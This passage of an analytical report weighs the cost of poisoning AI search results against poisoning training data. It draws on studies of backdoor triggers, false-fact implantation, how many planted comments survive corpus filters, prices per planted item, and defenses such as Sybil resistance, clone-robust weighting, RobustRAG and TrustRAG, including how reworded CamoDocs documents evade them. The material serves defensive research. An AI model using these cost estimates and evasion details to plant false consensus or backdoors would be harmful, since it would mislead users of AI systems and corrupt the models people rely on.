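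Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in natural disagreements on the web. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, they collected 1,094 questions on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or August 27, 1910. When many more documents supported one version, models working from memory tended to recall that version. They were more likely to give both versions when the rarer one had more documents. The best of the 32 models gave both on only 52.4% of the questions. Because reputable sources support both versions, the test doesn't show how a lie displaces a fact, but it does suggest that the relative number of documents matters.

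A model can also store both versions without settling on one. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) compared models trained on two conflicting biographies of the same person with models trained on only one. Both grew more confident through most of their layers, the successive stages of computation that lead to an answer, but the models trained on conflicting biographies became uncertain again in the last few. When true and false documents are nearly balanced, small changes in a question could therefore change the answer.

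No published study appears to have measured k\* while varying how often the true claim occurs in the training text. The available evidence suggests a combination of the constant and proportional patterns:

**k\* ≈ the larger of m and r × g**

Here m is the smallest number of documents that teaches a model anything new, g is the number of true statements in the corpus that contradict the planted claim, and r is the number of false statements needed to offset one true statement. If m is 250 and r is 1, an attacker needs 250 planted documents when g is 10 and 100,000 when g is 100,000. These values of m and r are guesses. The experiments with consistent false rules and with capitals suggest that r is near 1, but they used small models, and the capitals experiments also used an unusually large amount of false text.

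A single pretraining run could test this formula. Researchers could invent thousands of harmless facts and vary the number of true and false statements about each, from none to several thousand of each kind. Because the facts would be unrelated, researchers could measure the whole curve with one model. Repeating the run at several model sizes would show whether m and r change with scale.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

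Even for backdoors, clean data isn't always neutral. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German words, for a user named Michael. Earlier research had shown that a model can pass on a habit through unrelated output like this, but a copy of the original model never answered in German after training on the lists.

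The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy now answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else or nobody. When they held the total at 30,000 lists instead, the effect peaked at 58.7% with 30% of them poisoned, and fell to zero when all or none were.

Clarke and colleagues think the clean lists provide a contrast. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the model can attribute the German habit to either. The clean lists show that the task alone has nothing to do with German, which leaves the name. They express this in a simple formula for L, the fraction of the habit that the copy picks up:

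**L = 1 / (1 + c/x + c/(a + qy))**

Here x is the number of poisoned examples, y is the number of clean ones, and q is the similarity between the clean and poisoned tasks, from 0 to 1. The constant a represents the model's resistance to linking the habit with the task, and c represents its resistance to linking the habit with the name. The researchers use illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c. With those values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises that to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

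The effect has two limits. With 100,000 clean lists, the model still needed about 500 poisoned ones. And once the average batch contained fewer than one poisoned example, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again. The formula doesn't account for this second limit.

Souly and colleagues' largest run had only about one planted document per billion tokens, so almost every batch contained none, but the model still learned the backdoor. One reason could be that their documents displayed the gibberish directly, while the number lists only hinted at German. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. Their effect also disappeared when they removed the names, so it probably has little bearing on a plain false claim without a trigger.

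Some research describes the threshold as a share of the training data. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr in which poisoning less than about 5% of the data on which answers people prefer failed to create a universal backdoor. That study did not keep the number of poisoned examples fixed while varying the amount of clean data, so the threshold may have been a number of poisoned examples instead.

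A planted behavior also has to survive the rest of training. In Souly and colleagues' tests, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and their pretraining backdoors did not survive later fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors survived fine-tuning but backdoors for getting around safety rules mostly did not. Both teams used smaller models and simpler methods than leading companies do.

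The planted brand preferences also faded after Graf and colleagues trained their models on examples of helpful answers, and they faded most in the larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the largest kept about 14%. A number of planted documents that is large enough to affect a model during pretraining may therefore be too small to affect the product that people use.

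### How planted text reaches a training corpus

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described two ways to alter training data in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, first released in 2023. The first works on data sets that contain only a list of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the pages separately. If the owner of a listed domain lets it expire, someone else can buy it and change what later developers download. The second is to make false edits to Wikipedia. Developers often train on periodic copies of it, so an edit that lasts until the next copy is made can enter the training data even if an editor removes it soon afterwards.

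According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini's team argued that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma. The share would probably be smaller in newer collections, since Wikipedia provides only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus that Graf and colleagues studied. But if an attack's success depends on the number of planted documents rather than their share, a small share offers little protection, because 6.5% of Wikipedia's millions of articles is far more than 250 documents.

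Graf and colleagues looked at a much larger target, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They estimated the chance that a planted comment would reach a training corpus by following it through each stage:

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
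| The page passes language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes a quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

To get 250 planted comments into the corpus, an attacker would have to check about 192,000 pages (250 / 0.0013) and try to post on the roughly 6,500 that have a comment section.

The next table repeats the sum for the numbers of documents at which false claims typically took hold in Slocum and colleagues' tests.

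| Planted items needed in the corpus | Pages to attempt | Pages with a comment section |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 192,000 | 6,500 |
| 2,000 | 1.5 million | 52,000 |
| 10,000 | 7.7 million | 262,000 |

These figures are probably too low. Graf and colleagues inserted the comments into saved copies of pages, where no moderator or spam filter could remove them. Some real comment sections also require an account. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the backdoor experiment averaged 1,680 tokens and those in Slocum and colleagues' tests about 500. A comment may well teach a model less than a full document. The filters came from one open project, and the companies behind the leading models may use stricter ones.

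The type of planted text also affects whether it reaches the model. Advertisements can't carry a claim into most training sets, because the usual crawlers save a page before the advertisements load. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that this step removed the text planted to create gibberish backdoors but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false or biased claims. Rewriting is less likely to remove a plain claim because it is ordinary prose.

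Filters also remove honest text, so a topic can have less support in a corpus than it has on the web. Pan and colleagues found their disputed facts in pages that a standard quality filter rejects. Such a filter could easily reject an amateur page about the Ardmoor library. If it rejected the only page that gives 1931 and kept a more polished one that gives 1947, the model would learn about the library only from the false page.

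## Which is cheaper as a topic becomes more prominent, attacking retrieval or attacking training?

Retrieval is probably cheaper to attack at every level of prominence. The main exception would be if a fixed number of planted documents could teach a model a false fact no matter how many true ones the training data contained. In that case, training would tend to be cheaper to attack for the best-known facts.

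Three cases show how the costs change: an invented term, a little-known company and a well-known historical fact. Researchers have measured only some of the values in the cost formula, and the rest are assumptions, marked as such.

### The cost of being fetched

The estimates below run from $1.08 per post, the price in the $14 purchase, up to an assumed $10.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, which used nine articles on each topic, the estimated citation rates were 39% for the invented concept, 9% for the invented product and 5% for the much-discussed opinion. If every article had the same independent chance p of being cited, p was roughly 5.3%, 1.1% and 0.5%, respectively.

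The product is the closest substitute for a little-known company, because pages about either compete with pages about rivals. For the historical fact, 0.5% is probably the most an attacker could achieve, because an answer can include an additional opinion but only one date.

| Case | Documents needed (k\*) | Chance per post (p) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented term | 1 | 5.3% (from measurements) | $20–190 |
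| Little-known company | 1–3 (assumed) | 1.1% (from the invented product) | $100–2,700 |
| Well-known historical fact | 1–3 (assumed) | 0.05–0.5% (assumed) | $220–60,000 |

Between the first row and the last, k\* at most triples, while p falls by a factor of 10 to 100. Retrieval depth limits k\*, so extra honest pages mainly make each place harder to win.

Some of the ten tools are much cheaper to attack than the average. After first citing an article on the invented concept, Grok cited at least one such article in 93.7% of its later answers, and Doubao did so in 85.7%. Someone targeting only one such tool might need one or two posts instead of 19.

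The top of the range for the historical fact, $60,000, is less realistic because it assumes 6,000 posts at $10 each. In Liu and colleagues' volume test, citations per post had already fallen by almost three-quarters at 20 posts. An attacker with $60,000 would probably do better buying a few placements on strong sites.

### The cost of being learned

Graf and colleagues estimate that 0.13% of attempts to attack training succeed, but that figure covers all web pages, most of which have no comment section. On pages that have one, about 3.9% of planted comments would reach the training text, so an attacker would need about 25 comments for each success.

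The price of a comment is an assumption. Placing a link in a fake user profile is similar work, and in the 2010s researchers paid link sellers between $0.08 and $0.23 for each one. At those prices, each planted item in the corpus costs about $2 to $6.

The next table compares two possible thresholds. In the first, 250 documents are always enough. In the second, the attacker needs 250 documents or one for each true statement in the corpus, whichever is larger.

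| Case | True statements in the corpus (assumed) | Cost if k\* is constant | Cost if k\* rises with true statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented term | 0 | $500–1,500 | $500–1,500 |
| Little-known company | 20–500 | $500–1,500 | $500–3,000 |
| Well-known historical fact | 10,000–1 million | $500–1,500 | $20,000–6 million |

If the threshold is constant, prominence doesn't protect a topic from training attacks, and attacking training is cheaper than all but the luckiest retrieval attacks on a famous fact. If the threshold rises with the number of true statements, each additional one adds $2 to $6 to the cost of attacking training. Once the corpus holds more than 30,000 true statements, attacking retrieval is cheaper even at its highest estimated cost of $60,000.

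The results of the small experiments with false capitals and consistently wrong mathematics fit the rising threshold better. The figure of 250 documents also comes from a backdoor attack, whereas false claims typically took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Those numbers would raise the constant cost to between $4,000 and $60,000, which would remove most of the advantage of attacking training.

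A fact's protection may also differ between languages. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker could more easily saturate the text in a language with little online material. An event with a million accounts in English may have only a few hundred in such a language, although a model might still give the English version when answering in that language.

### Does a model's memory protect it from fetched text?

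The retrieval estimates assume that the reader model accepts the claims in retrieved documents. A model that learned the true answer from thousands of training documents might reject false claims, so prominence could protect a topic in a second way.

In *ClashEval*, an early measurement, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions and supplied one document with each, in which they had altered the answer. On questions they had answered correctly without the document, GPT-4o switched to the false answer 60.8% of the time and that year's Claude Opus 31.3%.

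Models switched less often when they were more confident of their own answer, or when the altered value was far from the truth. For example, GPT-4o put the maximum daily dose of one drug at 20 milligrams when the correct figure was 30. It switched to 45 when a document gave that figure, but kept its own answer when the document gave 300. In a separate comparison, adding four more retrieved documents cut GPT-4o's rate of accepting false answers from 58.2% to 38.3%.

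A more recent paper, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), tested directly whether fame helps. It divided 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, into thirds by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. The models then saw a one-sentence false answer either before the question, after giving their own answer, or with an instruction to rely on their own knowledge.

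| Share of false answers accepted | Before the question, best-known third | After own answer, least-known third | After own answer, best-known third | Told to use own knowledge, best-known third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 39.4% |
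| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 27.3% |

When the false sentence came first, four of the five models accepted it almost every time, however well known the subject was. Fame made a clear difference only when the model had already given an answer. Search tools usually fetch documents before they answer, so the first column is closer to how they work.

Even the resistance in the third column would not add much to the attacker's costs. A model that accepts 71% of false answers makes the attack about 1.4 times as expensive, and one that accepts 43% makes it about 2.3 times as expensive. Both increases are small compared with the 10- to 100-fold fall in p. Instructing the model to use its own knowledge would change the cost far more, but a search tool that always followed that instruction could not report anything new.

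The experiment may understate how well models resist attacks on very famous facts. The cutoff for the best-known third was below 3,000 page views a month, and no model answered more than 62% of all the questions correctly on its own. Many of the "conflicts" therefore involved questions that the model could not have answered correctly anyway.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, avoided that problem by using only questions that every model already answered correctly at least 80% of the time. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models a passage supporting a wrong answer. Across the five models combined, most responses adopted the wrong answer on every question set except one, whose false claims were openly absurd. Only about a third of responses mentioned that the passage conflicted with the model's prior knowledge.

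GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers most often. Gemini and the two open models often mentioned the conflict in their private reasoning but not in the explanation they gave the user. Being able to answer correctly is clearly not enough to make a model keep its answer. However, these were specialist exam questions, so they don't show how the same models would treat well-known facts, such as the date of a famous battle.

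*Memory vs. Context?* tested 31 open models and found that 17 were more likely to favor memory over context for frequent subjects. The effect disappeared in two of the largest, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. On average, models kept the memorized founder or headquarters of a company only 7% of the time, compared with 30% for national capitals. This is partly because the smaller models had never learned most of the company facts, but an attacker benefits whether a model never learned a fact or abandons it.

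All of these rates depend heavily on wording. In the same experiments, rephrasing the question changed one model's rate of relying on memory by up to 95 percentage points. In every model, a fluent false passage was also more persuasive than a bare false sentence, by a median of 19 points. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) found that the phrasing of the false statement matters too, although larger models and those trained to follow instructions were less easily swayed.

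Page views and word frequency may also be the wrong things to measure. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that models were hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or that people dispute, and that this predicted resistance better than popularity did. If so, a fixed historical date would be easier to overwrite than its fame suggests. Jeripity Venkata found the opposite among mostly stable facts, where page views predicted resistance and the number of edits to a subject's database entry did not. The question is still open, and it matters more for the historical case than for the other two.

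Models also follow fetched text even when they are told not to. In *Task Matters* (2025), models did worse on questions they were meant to answer from memory when a conflicting passage was present. Jeripity Venkata reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy on these questions fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the passage was plausible. GPT-5.5 did much better in the table, perhaps because Jeripity Venkata used a single bare sentence and warned the model that it might contain errors.

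Access to true documents doesn't always help either. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) placed one false article at the top of simulated search results, above the true ones. GPT-4o read the false article, stopped searching and reported 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), a single misleading document raised the rate at which research agents adopted a false conclusion from zero to 54.7%.

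On matters of opinion, what a model learned in training sometimes outweighs the arguments it is shown. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested nine models on 107 contested issues, such as whether golf is a sport. In 38.6% of model-issue pairs, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time before it saw any arguments. Authoritative arguments changed many of these positions, but every model in the full test had some issues on which even one-sided arguments had no effect.

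Most of these experiments give the model a false document directly, so they don't test the harder step of getting the model to retrieve it. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that chatbots almost always gave the right answer when they retrieved the right source, and that most errors came from retrieving the wrong one. The main protection for a prominent topic is therefore that a search is likely to return honest pages. What the model remembers from training adds a smaller and less reliable protection.

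### How each route affects the other

Wu and colleagues also tested cases in which the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong. The six models kept their wrong answer only 4% to 7% of the time. This makes attacking training less effective, because one accurate page will often override a planted claim. The claim would mainly matter when a model answers without searching or when the search finds nothing useful. However, the wrong answers in that test were probably guesses, and a claim learned from hundreds of documents may be harder to override.

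A planted memory can also help get planted pages fetched, because ChatGPT tends to search for brands it already favors. If training text taught a model to favor a little-known company, the model might then search for that company by name, which would raise p for every page about it.

A single false article can reach an AI system through both retrieval and training. A search tool may fetch it within days, and a crawler may save a copy that stays in the training text after the website deletes the original. But the article counts as only one document towards the training threshold. In Graf and colleagues' tests, 5.5% of the comment pages that survived conversion to plain text also passed the filters. If a crawler collected all 19 posts about the invented term and they passed at the same rate, about one would end up in the corpus.

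The 6,000 posts at the top of the range for the historical fact would leave about 330 documents in the training data. An attacker who had to post that much to be retrieved would therefore also pass the 250-document mark in training at no extra cost. But if the threshold rises with the number of true statements, 330 documents would be far too few.

### Speed, duration, reach and discovery

Cost per attack is a poor guide to danger if one attack lasts a week and the other lasts for years.

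| | Attacking retrieval | Attacking training |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | An hour to more than five days in live tests | No effect until developers train and release a new model |
| Duration | Until the page disappears, plus at least four days for some tools | As long as the model stays in use, and longer if later models use the same text |
| Reach | Varies by tool, since tools favor different websites | Potentially every developer who uses the same crawl |
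| Certainty | The attacker can check the answer and try again | The attacker can't check until release, and later training may erase the effect |
| Discovery | The page is public, and the answer often links to it | The answer has no link to the planted text |

One reason to treat retrieval as the practical threat is that people already manipulate it. *GEOHunter* (2026) describes a paid trade in China in which vendors publish clients' material through networks of accounts on sites that AI assistants retrieve. Buyers can see within days whether an answer has changed, and can spend more only where it hasn't. Much of the evidence on retrieval attacks also comes from commercial products on the live web, whereas the training experiments used models that the researchers trained themselves.

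Someone attacking training has to pay before knowing whether the attack worked. Graf and colleagues planted brand preferences as plain text, without the question-and-answer labels that a filter could easily catch. Before instruction tuning (further training on examples of helpful answers), this raised the preference for the promoted brand by more than 17 percentage points in their two largest models. After tuning, the effect was 0.1 points in one and slightly negative in the other, so a company selling this as a service would struggle to show its customers a result.

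Those who consider training the graver threat can accept all of this and still argue that a successful attack on training is harder to undo. A website can delete a false page, and a search company can stop returning it. When a model has learned a falsehood, somebody first has to notice it, and Graf and colleagues note that developers may then have to retrain the model from scratch to remove it.

Tian and Rizoiu's experiments show why that could be difficult. As they continued training a model on the false bushfire posts, the number of replies repeating the inflated figure of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3. But wrong decisions based on the number of people charged rose from 78 of 96 to 86. A developer who checked only for the false number would have concluded that the problem was fading. Training on neutral text also led to 68 wrong decisions, so the false posts account for only part of the total.

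Training on the correct fact did not always undo the effects of the false one. In one version of the capitals experiment, the researchers trained models on false statements in place of the true ones, then trained them on the truth. The models then preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. But in the yes-or-no test, the fixed rule picked the right capital only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same corrective training.

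That result is less alarming for attacks through the web, where planted documents are added to the true ones rather than replacing them. When Tian and Rizoiu added the false statements alongside the true ones, corrected models showed no consistent harm compared with models that had never seen the falsehoods. Both versions of the experiment used a single small model and three runs, so neither is a reliable guide to commercial systems.

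On present evidence, attacks on retrieval deserve more of the immediate attention because they are cheap, quick and already for sale. The lack of known training attacks on commercial models is less reassuring than it seems, because a false date learned in training would look like any other mistake, whereas the fake hot-dog ranking was easy to trace because the page was public.

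## What makes fake sources more expensive?

A defense can make a false consensus more expensive by raising k\*, so that the attacker needs more fake sources, or by lowering p, so that fewer attempts get through. But a rule that keeps out fakes can also keep out honest sources, because most of those are unknown to the system too. Computer scientists first studied this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where people's computers store files or run calculations for one another.

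Some networks keep copies of a file on several computers in case some fail or cheat. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), pointed out that the copies give no protection if one computer is posing as all of them. A trusted authority could check who owns each computer. Without such an authority, two strangers can directly prove they are different only by performing a task that one of them could not manage alone. For example, each might have to solve, within the same minute, a puzzle that takes all of an ordinary computer's power.

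Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

- An attacker with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as 1,000 participants.
- The tests have to happen at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can pass one test, free the computer and use it for the next identity, without limit.
- If a newcomer can join because q existing members vouch for it, an attacker who controls q members can admit any number of fakes.
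- Members who rely on vouching have to coordinate their tests. Otherwise, an attacker with the resources for one identity can show a different one to each group of q members. With 1,000 honest members and q set at 10, that makes 100 identities.

Douceur concluded that large networks cannot meet these conditions in practice, so they need an authority. Some already relied on one implicitly. For instance, a system that identifies computers by internet address or domain name depends on ICANN, the organization that coordinates both.

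Websites depend on ICANN too, but one owner can easily hold two domain names. A search engine could charge each site a fee, but if the fee were $10, an attacker with $10,000 could pay for 1,000 sites. A tool might read five documents, in which case three planted pages would be a majority, so the fee would have to exceed $3,333 to limit this attacker to two sites. An amateur historian wouldn't pay that much to publish a page about the Ardmoor library.

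Web identities can also be reused, just as one computer can be used to pass test after test. If a seller of planted posts pays $6 to verify an account and uses it for 100 customers, verification costs six cents per customer.

### Reputation and the copied network

A search engine can instead use the links or ratings that others provide to decide how far to trust a stranger. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, examined whether fake identities can defeat such systems. According to Traupman's summary, every symmetric system is vulnerable in theory. In a symmetric system, reputations depend only on the pattern of links, not on the participants' names.

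An attacker can exploit a symmetric reputation system by creating a fake counterpart for every participant and copying all the links between them. The most trusted participant then has an exact double, and the system has to give both the same reputation.

PageRank is symmetric, but TrustRank is asymmetric because it spreads trust only from sites that a person has checked. According to *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Cheng and Friedman also showed that certain asymmetric systems are Sybil-proof. The same paper examines a 2011 proof by Seuken and Parkes that systems with three particular properties cannot prevent some highly profitable Sybil attacks. It finds that the proof fails under a more rigorous definition of the attacker's benefit, so whether a system is safe depends partly on what an attacker has to gain.

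Even a Sybil-proof reputation system may not protect a tool that counts sources. "Sybil-proof" usually means that creating extra identities can't raise the reputation of any one of them. Suppose a site's reputation is the amount of trust that can flow to it from a checked site, and the links into an attacker's group can carry three units in total. No fake in the group can score above three. But if the system measures each fake separately, a thousand of them can score three each, and a tool that added up the scores would give the group 3,000.

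### Limiting the number of fakes

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) proposes limiting how many fakes get in by using a social network in which each link represents trust between two people. An attacker can create any number of fake members and link them to one another, but each link to the honest part of the network, called an attack edge, requires winning over a real person.

To judge a stranger, a member and the stranger each follow a random chain of links through the network, and the member accepts the stranger if the two chains meet. Chains that start from honest members usually meet because they soon spread through the honest part of the network, while chains that start from fakes mostly stay among the fakes because few links connect them to honest members.

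The number of accepted fakes depends on the number of attack edges, which are the links between real people and fakes, however many fakes the attacker creates. In a network of n people, SybilGuard accepts at most on the order of √n × log n fakes per attack edge. Its successor, SybilLimit, reduces this to the order of log n. In simulations with a million members, SybilLimit accepted about 10 fakes per attack edge, compared with about 2,000 for SybilGuard.

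This is strong protection for a system that consults the whole population, because at 10 fakes per attack edge, an attacker would need 100,000 attack edges to match a million honest members. But it is weak protection for a tool that reads five documents, because a single attack edge would admit more than the three fakes needed for a majority. If links from established websites served as the trusted links, buying one at the $461 average for strong sites could be enough. A tool could raise that price by using at most one document from the sites that enter through the same trusted link. An attacker would then need three links to place three fakes, which would cost about $1,383.

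The method also assumes that honest people are well connected to one another. A small community with few outside links looks much like an attacker's group, so its members may fail the test.

### Limiting what a newcomer can change

Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami took another approach in 2007 with the influence limiter, which they designed for systems that recommend products or films. It admits everyone but gives each new rater very little influence. Whenever a rater submits a report, the system updates its prediction:

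**new prediction = (1 − w) × old prediction + w × prediction with the report fully counted**

Here w is the rater's reputation, capped at 1. Once the right answer is known, the system calculates how much full use of the report would have reduced the old prediction's error. It multiplies this reduction by w and adds the result to the rater's reputation. If the report would have increased the error, the system subtracts the increase times w.

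With errors measured from 0 to 1, a rater's total net damage cannot exceed the reputation it started with. If each newcomer starts with a reputation of 0.001, a thousand fake raters can together do at most one unit of damage, enough to turn one perfect prediction into a completely wrong one.

This protection means honest newcomers must wait before their reports count fully. If each of an honest rater's reports would cut the error by 0.1 when fully counted, the rater's reputation grows by 10% per report and takes 73 reports to rise from 0.001 to 1. To keep the total damage the same with ten times as many fakes, the system would have to start everyone at 0.0001, and the honest rater would need 97 reports.

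In 2008 Resnick and Sami proved that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. A system that limits the damage from n fake identities to c units must discard an amount of useful information from each genuine rater that grows at least in proportion to log(n/c). Because the growth is logarithmic, defending a large system against many more fakes adds only modestly to the loss.

The influence limiter is harder to apply to web pages because it must eventually be given the right answer. A film service soon finds out whether a customer liked a film, but a search tool may never get confirmation of when the Ardmoor library opened. The limit also covers only net damage, so an attacker could still gain influence on trivial questions and use it on an important one. Yu et al. (2008) make a similar objection to any system that judges members by past behavior.

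### What websites could pay with

Checking a website's age screens out newly created sites, but an attacker can register domains years in advance. At an assumed $10 a year each, holding ten domains for five years costs $500. An attacker can also skip the wait by buying lapsed domains, as many private blog networks apparently did. A search engine can reduce this problem by restarting a site's age when its ownership changes, though honest buyers would lose their site's history too.

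Anyone can copy true facts, so a record of accuracy would be a better test if only original and difficult statements counted, such as a local paper's reports that other sources later confirmed. But few honest sites would have many such statements.

Requiring each source to have a legally identified owner comes closest to Douceur's trusted authority. Spammers once paid more than a hundred times as much for phone-verified accounts as for basic email accounts. The accounts were for different services, but the gap suggests that even a weak check can raise the price considerably. A named owner may also face legal consequences if the fakery is discovered, a risk that a registration fee doesn't create. The requirement would exclude people with good reasons to write anonymously, and an attacker could still hide behind a shell company.

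An attacker usually needs the owner's agreement to get a link from a trusted site, but can choose which owner to ask. The protection is therefore only as strong as the most careless trusted site, and it weakens as a search engine adds trusted sites to its list to cover more subjects.

### Removing duplicates

Most current defenses for AI search let anyone create an identity for free and look for signs of coordination in the text. The simplest defense removes near-copies. Lee and Kim tested several filters on 500 groups of six planted passages, some nearly identical and others with varied wording. They also measured how often the filters flagged two honest passages on the same topic.

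| Filter | Near-identical groups flagged | Varied groups flagged | Honest pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 60% of words shared | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| Similarity in meaning of at least 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Similarity in meaning of at least 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Similarity in meaning of at least 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |

The word-overlap filter failed completely against fakes with varied wording. Filters that compare meaning did better, but catching the last of the fakes meant flagging many more honest passages. Among the 45 pairs formed by ten honest pages on one topic, such a filter would flag fewer than one on average at the 0.95 setting and more than five at 0.90. Removing honest copies does little harm, but pages also resemble each other when their writers independently report the same fact.

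The middle setting seems a reasonable compromise, but flagging a group doesn't necessarily stop it. If only two of the six passages are too similar, removing one still leaves five.

Another filter flagged 99% of the varied groups by looking for text that the small language model GPT-2 predicts easily, with a perplexity below 100. Lee and Kim don't report its false-alarm rate, which could be very high because GPT-2 also predicts most well-written encyclopedia prose easily.

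Clone-robust weighting keeps near-copies but makes them share influence. Bara describes a 2026 version by Berriaud and Wattenhofer that works with any measure of distance between reports. Ten almost identical pages would have roughly the influence of one, so adding more would never overturn two clearly different honest pages, and k\* becomes infinite for crude copying. For reworded copies, the protection depends on the distance measure, and no measure based only on the reports can always distinguish copies from independent findings.

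An attacker can get around either approach by having a language model reword the passages, which costs almost nothing. Lee and Kim's tests with a reader model showed that the rewording may even make the attack more effective.

### Reading each document separately

When a model reads all the fetched documents together, one persuasive planted page can override several genuine ones. RobustRAG, a defense by Chong Xiang and colleagues, prevents this by having the model answer from each document separately. RobustRAG then keeps the keywords that appear in enough of those answers, and the model uses these keywords to write a final answer.

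This separation makes it possible to guarantee an answer against a certain number of planted documents. The reasoning is easiest to follow for a plain vote. Let a be the number of documents that support the leading answer and b the number that support its closest rival. An attacker who replaces j documents can take at most j votes from the leader and give j to the rival. The leader is certain to win if

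**a − j > b + j, which means j < (a − b) / 2**

Suppose a tool fetches ten pages about the Ardmoor library and picks the most common date. Eight give 1931, one gives 1947 and one gives no date. Each time a planted page saying 1947 replaces a page saying 1931, the lead of seven shrinks by two. Since 7 / 2 is 3.5, three planted pages can't change the answer, however persuasive they are, but four can make 1947 win by five to four. RobustRAG uses the same kind of worst-case reasoning for keywords.

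If only two of the ten pages give 1931 and the rest give no date, the guarantee doesn't cover even one planted page, because that page could replace one of the two and tie the vote. More honest pages giving 1931 therefore raise k\*, but only until they fill all ten places, and even then the guarantee covers at most four planted pages. A thousand more honest pages wouldn't raise k\* further, though they might keep planted pages out of the top ten.

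*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested RobustRAG, plain voting and several other defenses with a retrieval depth of five. The table shows the attack success rate for 1,000 questions with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. The single-document attack comes from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, and the ten similar documents come from the PoisonedRAG method. The researchers' own attack, also called CamoDocs, mixes false passages with ordinary ones and changes some words so that the documents seem less alike to software that compares meaning.

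| Defense | One document | Ten similar documents | Ten CamoDocs documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing very unpredictable text | 85.5% | 65.1% | 75.9% |
| Removing text that repeats the question | 5.5% | 7.6% | 75.2% |
| Separate answers, then a plain vote | 20.4% | 55.1% | 59.2% |
| RobustRAG | 50.5% | 52.9% | 53.1% |
| TrustRAG (clustering) | 30.0% | 8.2% | 29.1% |

The top row is close to having no defense, because Jung and colleagues set the filter to accept anything up to the highest perplexity they found in an honest document, about 20,500. The CamoDocs documents averaged about 400. A stricter filter might have caught more of them, while also rejecting some honest pages.

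Voting cut the success rate of a single planted document from about 85% to 20%, so someone trying to plant many falsehoods would need about four times as many attempts for each success. Voting was much less effective against ten documents. In the CamoDocs test, planted text filled about 4.7 of the five places, so the attacker already had the majority that voting requires.

RobustRAG performed surprisingly poorly against a single planted document. Its guarantee is meant to cover one planted document out of five, yet the attack succeeded half the time, and 61.5% of the time with the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. Much of this is probably because many of the questions require facts from two documents. When the model reads each honest document alone, it may find no answer, leaving the planted document as the only one with a definite claim. The guarantee holds only when enough honest documents each contain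 the full answer.

In Jung and colleagues' tests, removing text that repeats the question reduced accuracy less than any other successful defense when there was no attack, by at most 3.3 percentage points. It works because many laboratory attacks copy the user's question into the planted text to improve its ranking. The CamoDocs attack doesn't copy the question, so the filter barely affects it.

### Removing documents that cluster together

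TrustRAG, by Huichi Zhou and colleagues, looks for coordination among the documents a search returns. It sorts them into two groups by meaning and discards a group whose members are suspiciously alike. It also removes documents that conflict with what the model learned in training.

This was the most effective defense against CamoDocs, although the attack still succeeded on 29.1% of questions. The rate was 23.9% with GPT-5.4 mini and 8.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5, perhaps because the models differ in what they remember.

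The attack succeeded less often when Jung and colleagues planted more documents. Its success rate fell from 29.1% with 10 documents per question to 26.8% with 15, 24.0% with 20 and 19.0% with 25. They produced the extra documents by cutting the same drafts into smaller pieces, so weaker text could account for part of the decline. But planted documents' share of the text left after TrustRAG's filtering also fell, from 70% to 48%, which suggests that the larger groups were easier to detect. The single-document attack's success rate fell more sharply, from 30.0% to 8.3%, when the researchers planted ten documents instead of one.

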